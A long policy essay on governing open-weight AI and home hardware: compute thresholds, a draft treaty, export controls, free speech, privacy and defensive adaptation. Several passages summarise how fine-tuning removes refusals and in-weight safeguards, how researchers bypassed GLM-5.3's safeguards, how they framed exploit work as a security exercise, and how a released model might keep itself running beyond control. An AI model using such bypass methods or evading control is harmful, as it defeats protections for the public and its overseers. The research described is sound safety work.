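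An AI limiter would be harder to design. Ethereum mining is one particular calculation that games don't use, but modern games sharpen their images with small AI models, which rely on the same matrix arithmetic as language models. A limiter would have to tell the two apart, perhaps by model size or memory use, but video editors and scientists also need large amounts of memory. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to want the mining limiter, since it sold separate cards to miners. It has no such reason to make its gaming cards worse at AI, which has become one of their selling points.

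### Rules on inference

Since training rules don't cover what happens afterwards, some researchers want to regulate inference as well. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU, US and British approaches and finds that none of their thresholds triggers any duty for inference. Ansari then rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, 15 of which rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses.

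Most of these measures need a provider between the user and the model. Ansari finds that they work against ordinary users of a cooperative provider, but that none is adequate when a well-equipped state runs the model itself. Fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, such as refusals, but controls on the provider's platform can remain.

A private computer has no such platform. Ansari treats home hardware as a gap in these measures' coverage and does not rate it separately. Rules on inference could greatly improve oversight of large-scale serving, which training thresholds miss, but they would widen the difference between what people can do through a company and at home.

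### A treaty that draws the line at 16 chips

The strictest detailed proposal is a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods, and the treaty is meant to prevent that. The United States and China would lead it and would need to bring in nearly every other country.

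The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, the models trained over the internet, would both have needed approval.

To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a registered facility. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would check what the chips were being used for. A large data centre could stay where it is, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into one and use them remotely.

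Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s as a compromise. Sixteen H100s working efficiently would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, but two years to reach the ban at 10^24. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would slow secret training further, but the clusters would also be harder to find. According to the paper, authorities could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000. Finding 1,000 is less certain, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 "may start to become quite difficult". The proposed limit is well below 100, so a search could miss clusters just above it.

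The limit also applies to memory, and here the draft might catch more than Scher and colleagues intended. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB. Exceeding that would take 41 RTX 5090 cards, costing about $270,000, but only three Mac Studios with 512 GB each, costing about $67,000. The three Macs would be far slower than 16 H100s and of little use for training a large model. They would count only if the treaty treats a Mac's shared memory as "accelerator memory", which negotiators would have to settle.

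Nearly everything people now do with local models would remain legal. The draft lets them run existing open-weight models because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop that once the weights are public. Even a 4-bit copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about 1 TB, would fit on an unregistered cluster. Home fine-tuning would also remain legal. Nous Research's project used less than a thousandth of the computation that would trigger monitoring.

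Algorithmic progress would make any fixed limit on the size of unmonitored clusters steadily less effective. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so the limit would have to fall just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about a fifth of an H100, or one gaming card, in four years. If the computation needed fell 60-fold each year, the highest published estimate, the limit would have to drop that far in 13 months.

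The draft therefore also restricts research into better AI methods, and this restriction is its most controversial feature. The alternative would be to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable".

### Restraining training and restraining use

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, examines how governments could lose the ability to impose something like it. The argument depends on training needing far more hardware than inference. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a handful can run it. Inspectors can watch a few hundred large sites for prohibited training, but if a dangerous model already exists, they have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

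Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint impossible or much more expensive, and classifies each by whether governments could reverse it. Governments could reverse a refusal to allow inspections if their leaders changed their minds, but they would struggle to find chips that have already spread to many owners. Barnett considers five of the developments almost impossible to undo. Two are discoveries, which people can't be made to forget: better training methods and new, more efficient kinds of AI. The other three are creating a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing a model that can keep itself running.

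The broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that can cause a catastrophe directly, models that could help build such a model, and any model that someone could modify to do either. Barnett writes that existing models don't meet the definition. People may disagree about which future models do, and nobody has a reliable test. Barnett acknowledges this and concludes that governments should act early because they may not notice the point of no return until they have passed it.

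The recommendations mostly concern data-centre chips. Governments should find out where those chips are, keep chip production in a few countries, and require location checks in new chips. Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and giving them access through the cloud. That could prevent many small private clusters, but it would put some burden on universities and companies with good reasons to own their machines. A gaming card would matter only if it could train a dangerous model by itself, and Barnett thinks compute governance would probably be infeasible by then.

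The central claim does not depend on the institute's view of superintelligence. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, whether or not the model is dangerous. Rules on computing power therefore have to work before a dangerous model's weights get out, because afterwards they can only limit how many copies run at once and how much further training anyone does.

### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

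The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a more fundamental criticism of compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable, and that a model trained with more computation isn't necessarily more dangerous. Thresholds also don't account for improvements that developers and users can make to a model after training.

Ansari cites a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to get a highly capable model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a smaller model into a larger one, or use far more computation for inference. To illustrate the last, Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts at each problem or reasons for much longer.

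The first three of these matter for home users mainly because companies can use them to build the models that people download. Heavy use of inference is less of a worry on a home computer, which is too slow to make up for a model's weak training by running it for much longer. The developers who could best exploit this loophole have data centres, which authorities can find by other means.

Defenders of thresholds treat FLOP as a rough measure of danger, but one that regulators can estimate before a model is trained, when nobody can reliably predict its abilities. Ansari considers thresholds useful for a first screening, to pick out the models whose abilities regulators should then test. R1 shows that this screening can miss a strong model, at least when an unusually efficient developer builds it with less computation than the threshold.

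### Legal objections

Privacy law would make it hard to extend any of these instruments to private machines. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would receive information from chips that report on their own use, how that body would protect it, and whether collecting it would violate privacy rights or expose trade secrets. To limit these risks, they would have chips report only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and never the training data.

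American courts have not decided whether the government could make manufacturers cooperate. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it unlock the iPhone of a suspect in the San Bernardino terrorist attack. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could rule. Bernabei and colleagues expect some companies to resist reporting chips as Apple resisted the FBI, although the largest AI developers have said they are willing to work with governments on safety.

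A reporting chip in a home computer would also raise privacy concerns. In *Kyllo*, the US Supreme Court required a warrant even to scan a home from the street with a thermal camera, and the chip would be inside the house. Checks on inference would intrude more than checks on training, because the questions people ask a model can reveal their health, politics or plans. Property rights would be another obstacle to the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take private chips for public use, but the Constitution would require it to pay the owners.

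International rules also take time. Bernabei and colleagues note that the United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute came into force 11 years later. If home computers stay about a year behind the frontier, many generations of models could reach them in that time. Bernabei and colleagues still think the main obstacle is political, not technical. That is plausible for data centres but much less so for home computers.

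### What each instrument reaches

The table applies the instruments to four activities. A "small private cluster" means anything from a few linked desktops to a server with about eight data-centre chips. The entries for chip counters, registries and the treaty assume that governments have introduced these measures and that they work as planned.

| Instrument | Frontier training | Large-scale serving | Small private cluster | One home machine |
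|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compute thresholds | Yes, if developers report honestly | Only through the developer's duties | No | No |
| Chip registry | Shows who has the chips | Shows who has the chips | Only if it includes small sales | No |
| Location checks on exported chips | Can reveal smuggled chips | Can reveal smuggled chips | Only for exported data-centre chips | No |
| Counters on chips | Yes | Yes | Only with new chips | No, for any machine in use today |
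| Identity checks by cloud companies | Yes, on rented chips | Yes, on rented chips | Only if the user rents it | No |
| Export controls | Slow it down in targeted countries | Slow it down in targeted countries | Make it harder abroad | Affect only the fastest cards, and only abroad |
| Rules on inference | No | Yes, with a cooperative provider | No | No |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | Bans it above 10^24 FLOP | Allows it at monitored sites | Usually too small to register | Allows it |

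## Can a dangerous model be stopped before its weights are published?

A model can be kept off private computers only before its weights are published. Afterwards, nobody can recall the copies, and even a government that seized thousands could not verify that none were left. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that current rules are not equipped to deal with this.

A government can withdraw a closed model quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the weights had been public, the order would have made no difference to anyone who had already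 downloaded them.

Even physical equipment is hard to get back. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American phone networks. The government knew who owned the equipment, but according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), approved costs grew to $4.98 billion and the work is still unfinished after six years.

### Safeguards inside the weights

A model trained to refuse harmful requests still contains the knowledge needed to answer them, so anyone who can alter its weights can undo that training. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are harder to remove.

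Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal processing of text on a forbidden topic while processing other text normally. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to resist it. A third method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that attackers can consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often within a few dozen. They did not test TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate, and because earlier studies found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

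O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and Oxford University tried keeping the dangerous material out of the training data instead. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data without the text that a filter had linked to biological weapons.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a long technical list. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went into the training data. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents for the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

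The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. They had to clean up the test first, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. On the harder version of the cleaned-up test, where a model could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not measurably drop.

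To simulate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack for more than ten times as long as models with the earlier safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles defeated circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about weapons.

How much protection this gives depends on how much compute the attacker has. By the usual formula, the fine-tuning attack took about 1.3×10^19 FLOP, which is around 44 hours on one gaming card and about 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the models originally. The experiments don't show what an attack with a hundred times as much compute would do. But an attacker would also need to find the right texts, and someone who can find them has less need of the model.

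A filtered model can still use dangerous material that a user pastes in or a search tool retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The researchers point out that a person who can find such documents could also read them without a model, which limits how much the model adds. They also tried training models on false information about the topic, but this didn't improve on filtering and in many cases raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

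Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is in a fairly small and recognisable set of texts. A developer can't do the same for hacking without removing much of what makes a model good at programming, and no filter can remove the ability to write a convincing email. The models in the experiment were also weak by current standards, and a stronger one might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its knowledge.

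### Testing a model the way an attacker would use it

Developers have often tested open-weight models by checking whether they refuse dangerous requests, but this is poor evidence of safety because users can change the model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI built and tested the most dangerous version it could.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who has expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the refusals from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained one version, which had a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another at hacking, using 264 practice challenges. OpenAI did not release either version.

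OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the decision to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly raise the biological abilities of open models in general.

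The answer to both was no. The biology version beat o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Training hardly improved the hacking version, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

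This is much better evidence than a refusal test, though OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues also list several ways a real attacker might do better than they did: they used small training sets and simple tools, and they did not put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so the comparison with other companies' models was uneven.

A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject probably has to remove nearly all the texts about it from the training data. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had seen the full amount. This result seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but the two findings are compatible if a model can learn most of a subject from half the texts.

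Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on comparisons with already public models. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a developer can justify every release, and after enough releases the public has a very dangerous model that nobody decided to allow. A fixed limit on ability avoids this.

The paper predicted that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued, and in biology they may already have done so. OpenAI first treated one of its systems as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution. If the usual lag has held, models that run on a gaming card have since matched that system's general capability, though they probably know less biology.

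Government testers often see an open-weight model too late to stop it. AISI and CAISI both assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai had released it, so their assessments could help defenders prepare but could not keep the model from anyone. In August 2026, the White House set up a framework for testing models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review, and the text explicitly says it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else.

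### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights under a free and open licence, along with information about the model's design and use. They still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

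The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The duties attached to that status, including tests with simulated attacks, apply whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission can also give the status to a model below the compute threshold because of its abilities or reach. Only then could these duties cover most models that people run at home.

Some models called open may not qualify for the exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not free and open if it requires a separate agreement from large users. Sharma notes that the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 has such a clause for large hosting businesses.

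The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a closed model, that could end its use within hours. For an open model, the developer could stop offering the file, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

### Where American export controls could work

The United States has never enforced an export control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included one, but it covered only certain advanced closed-weight models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) puts the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. The control was meant to stop companies from sending secret weights abroad, so it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025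 that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it on November 19, 2026.

General export law could still apply when a model is published. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that offering software for download outside the United States counts as an export, so the government could in principle require an American developer to get a licence before uploading a particular model. After publication, the government mostly loses this option, because export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can already get for free.

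A Just Security article argues that requiring an export licence would destroy the core of open access, because developers would have to check who their users are. It also argues that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States, where an American citizen can download a model without exporting it.

According to Axios, the US administration has weighed putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to them without a licence. It has also considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they host Chinese models. Both measures would affect cloud companies and download sites, which have lawyers and assets to protect, but would do little about model weights already on someone's laptop.

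The limits Congress has enacted are narrower still. Sharma points out that they all apply to the government's own purchases and systems. One requires DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon computers within 30 days. Sharma adds that an outright ban on downloads might not be lawful.

The chip rule of November 2026 could delay future open models from China. It requires a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a combined performance rating of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a year.

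### China's draft controls and a proposed American ban

China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption reflects the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. The simplified licensing suggests that officials could still review some new models before release, which is the only time they can stop them.

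Uren (2026) had expected something like this because he doubted, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the Chinese government would stay comfortable with its companies giving the public ever more powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. The draft is milder than a ban, and Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B seven weeks later.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover models already in use.

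The dispute is about the precursor traits, and how they are defined matters for private machines. If the definition covered only systems well beyond today's, the law would apply to a few large developers, whom inspectors could check. But including traits that current models have could immediately make a file on many people's computers illegal, with no practical way to find it. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would mostly affect companies with data centres.

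### A law that does reach private computers

Britain has made it an offence to possess, create, adapt or supply an AI tool made to produce sexual abuse images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government introduced the offence in 2025 as part of the Crime and Policing Bill. It can apply to the kind of custom model that the Internet Watch Foundation found on a dark-web forum, even if police find no images.

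Police still have to find a suspect by other means, but they can then charge that person just for having the tool. The law also gives websites a clear reason to remove such models, and it may discourage people from trying one.

The offence works because it covers only tools made or adapted for a purpose that is always criminal, so it does not apply to someone with an ordinary image model. A similar offence could cover a model fine-tuned specifically to design biological weapons, but it could not sensibly extend to a general-purpose model that contains some dangerous biological knowledge, because most people who have such a model use it for something else.

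Under laws against abuse imagery, developers also risked committing a crime if they tested whether their models could produce such images. In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to let authorised developers and child-protection groups run these tests, so that they can detect this ability before a model is released.

### Are weights speech?

In the United States, any requirement to get a licence before publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The challengers could cite a good precedent, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a professor contested export rules that kept him from publishing encryption programs online. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

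Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases the case on two other rights. Americans have a right to receive information from any source and judge it for themselves, and companies have a right to editorial control, which for AI developers covers the choice of training data, goals and guardrails. On this view, banning a model is like banning a reference book because some readers might misuse it. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that there is a case for treating language models themselves as "pure speech", since they are models of human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply their strictest test, which few laws survive.

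The main reply is that people can't read weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that source code lets humans express ideas to each other, while weights mostly work as instructions for a machine. Even an expert can learn almost nothing from a list of 27 billion numbers until a computer runs the model. Salib (2024) argues that no protected speaker is expressing anything through a model's outputs, because developers design these systems to produce text on practically anything, including ideas that neither they nor their users hold. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools people use for speech, though less than it gives to speech itself.

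The replies are stronger on whether weights are speech than on how a government may restrict them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. Yet they classify restrictions on the release of open models as a prior restraint, a rule that stops publication in advance. American courts treat such rules with great suspicion. The concession is notable because Scher helped draft the treaty that would ban large training runs. A second Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional but argues that safety laws are not unconstitutional as such.

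In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights under the First Amendment unclear but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), allowing censors to operate only if they decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and went promptly before a judge. A licensing system for models could meet similar conditions if it relied on published tests for a few severe dangers, but probably not if officials could hold back any model they considered too capable.

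### Privacy and political freedom

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes the civil-liberties case for open-weight models in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). He describes a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI assistant to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, a company holds a record of her plans that governments can demand and spies or dishonest employees can steal. A model running on her own laptop creates no such record elsewhere.

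Closed models also usually require a credit card from a bank the provider trusts. Gladstein says this shuts out billions of people, many of them living under authoritarian governments. Anyone can download an open model for free. The foundation has trained dozens of activists to use AI assistants, and they have built online museums about political prisoners, apps for prisoners' families, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. Gladstein argues that people can't resist a government that uses AI for surveillance and censorship unless they have AI too.

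This is the hardest objection to answer, because running a model beyond anyone else's reach protects the dissident but also prevents oversight. A company can't offer her the same protection by promising to keep her data private, since a court or a secret police force can make it break the promise. A ban would not keep AI from the governments she fears, because they have their own data centres and can train or buy models.

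The usual reply is that someone planning a protest or building a website doesn't need the most dangerous models. These tasks take general skill, and models that already fit on a good laptop have plenty of it. Nobody can take those models away, so a limit on future releases would leave this person with at least what they have today. A developer could also publish a model without knowledge of viruses, and it would be just as useful to them.

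Hardware limits also weaken the argument somewhat. Gladstein concedes in the Journal of Democracy that local AI is still at an early stage and that models small enough to run on a phone aren't powerful enough for the assistants activists need. Many of the people he has in mind can't afford a laptop with 48 GB of memory. Even those who can afford one risk a police raid, in which officers could find the chats on the disk.

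None of this fully answers the objection. If the most capable models stay closed while governments keep improving theirs, the dissident falls further behind every year. A restriction limited to a few proven dangers would do her little harm, but she has good reason to worry about who would decide what counts as dangerous.

### Competition and research

Open models also limit the power of a few large companies. Businesses can adapt an open model to their own needs and don't have to accept a supplier's prices. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims. Some calls for restriction are self-interested. Uren cites a source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby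 for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

Defenders of open models also have commercial interests. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Sharma notes that Alibaba gives Qwen away to attract customers to its cloud business. The argument about competition could still be right, but it applies to open models in general. A rule that held back one model in fifty because it had failed a safety test would leave the market much as it is.

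Independent researchers have more to lose, since many experiments require the weights. O'Brien and colleagues could not have used a company's website to test how a model responds to fine-tuning, and they published their own models so that others could check and extend the work. Companies could give selected researchers access to closed weights, but the companies would then choose who examines them.

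Open weights can help defenders too, as when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. The closed models had refused to help because, according to Uren, their providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. None of its sensitive data left the company.

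Providers can partly close that gap by giving vetted security firms access to models with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. But these programmes favour well-known firms, and a small company that has just found an intruder in its network can't wait for approval.

### When one country stops and others publish

A Just Security article argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States probably would not slow Chinese progress. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a frontier model, so they would build on Chinese ones. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the U.S. Senate, makes a similar complaint about the order to Anthropic. It warns that "ad hoc and unpredictable" controls give companies more reason to adopt open models from China, which no American official can switch off.

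An American ban on new open models would change very little for home users at first, because the best model for a gaming card is Chinese. If China alone stopped releasing open models, its existing ones would remain available, and American companies would have only a small gap to close before offering better ones. In either case, the models available to home users would improve somewhat more slowly.

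If the United States and China both held back the same kinds of model, the effect would be much larger, because a handful of companies in those countries make nearly all the leading open models. Neither government seems ready to do that. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the Trump administration defends open-weight development while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models. That complaint is about theft, so it would not apply to a dangerous Chinese model trained without copying.

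A joint limit would also have to cover distillation and small models. Otherwise a company could keep a large model closed, use it to train a small one, and publish the small one. The limit would also only delay publication. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^23 in a little over four years. The scattered participants who trained Covenant-72B have already used more than that.

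## What protects people when private use cannot be watched?

Limits on publication can only delay the spread of capable AI, so people also need defences that work without anyone monitoring the machine it runs on. Examples are secure software, bank checks on payments, and DNA companies' screening of orders. Most of these take time to build, so how well they protect people depends largely on how early their builders learn which AI capabilities to expect.

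### The head start

New abilities appear first in closed models, and open-weight models take months to match them. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". During it, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. Toner proposes this preparation as an alternative to trying indefinitely to keep dangerous models from spreading.

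The argument starts from the same weakness that limits compute governance. A given AI ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, needs less hardware every year. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb needing less uranium each year, until the soil in a large garden contains enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

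In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues assume that an AI ability has already spread and look for places to interrupt the harm afterwards. If a criminal wants to steal company secrets with fraudulent emails, the company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that a theft does less damage (remedy).

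A head start helps only if the defences are in place before it runs out:

time to notice the danger + time to build a defence + time to install it everywhere < lag

An attacker can rent a machine to run large open-weight models, so the relevant lag is theirs, which is about half a year for cyber abilities. Models that run on home computers lag by some months more. Societies usually take much longer than half a year to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well understood.

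Toner thinks companies can gain time by delaying open versions of new abilities, and testers can gain it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. The plan could still fail if several threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly made already published models much better at hacking. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

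### Firefox in 2026

Software security has provided the clearest test so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave selected security teams access through Project Glasswing. The teams found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

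Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its access well. It fixed 423 security flaws in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

The head start ended in late August, between four and five months after it began, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had announced the model two weeks earlier and used the interval to test its safeguards and let chosen security partners try it. But Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, got past the safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks.

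In October, Epoch AI tested what GLM-5.3 could do with the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships the new version, so a skilled reader can work out from a fix what is wrong with the version people still use. To imitate an attacker with little skill, the researchers gave the model the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on that version's release date (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who visited it.

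It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Setting up the experiment cost much more, bringing the total spent on Firefox to over $100,000. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also used an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

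### What hardware the attack needed

In the study, the researchers paid hosting companies to run GLM-5.3 in data centres, rather than running it on a home computer. The companies could have read every request, but their safeguards didn't stop the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise. An offender attempting this kind of attack would therefore have lost little by using an online service instead of a private computer.

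The full model is too large for most private owners to run. Tech Jack Solutions says the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, needs at least eight H100s, which is a small server. freeCodeCamp's *GPT-5.4 vs GLM-5* says the older GLM-5 fits on a Mac with 256 GB of memory only when compressed to about 2 bits per weight, which makes it less accurate.

Z.ai has also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4.8 bits per weight, it would take up 192 GB and fit on a Mac that costs about $11,000. Epoch AI's results are for the full model and don't show whether Flash could do the same.

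A home machine would also be slow. Hosts charge $0.80 to $1 per million tokens of input for GLM-5. If GLM-5.3 costs about the same, $1,000 buys very roughly a billion tokens. A laptop with an M5 Max chip would need almost four days to process that many with Qwen4-35B-A3B, and more than a month with a model that uses ten times as many parameters per token. By then Mozilla would have shipped the fix. An attacker in a hurry therefore has good reason to rent machines from a cloud company, which would at least have a payment record.

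### Fixing takes longer than finding

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If Mozilla publishes its fixes evenly through the week, each one is public for an average of three and a half days before it ships, still longer than the two days GLM-5.3 had. Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

That would help less than it once did, because AI models can also work from finished programs without the source code. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security updates for Windows, whose source code is secret, and the model turned eight of them into complete attacks. Attackers may also react to a published fix within minutes. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in August someone scanned a proposed security fix for the programming language OCaml ten minutes after it appeared.

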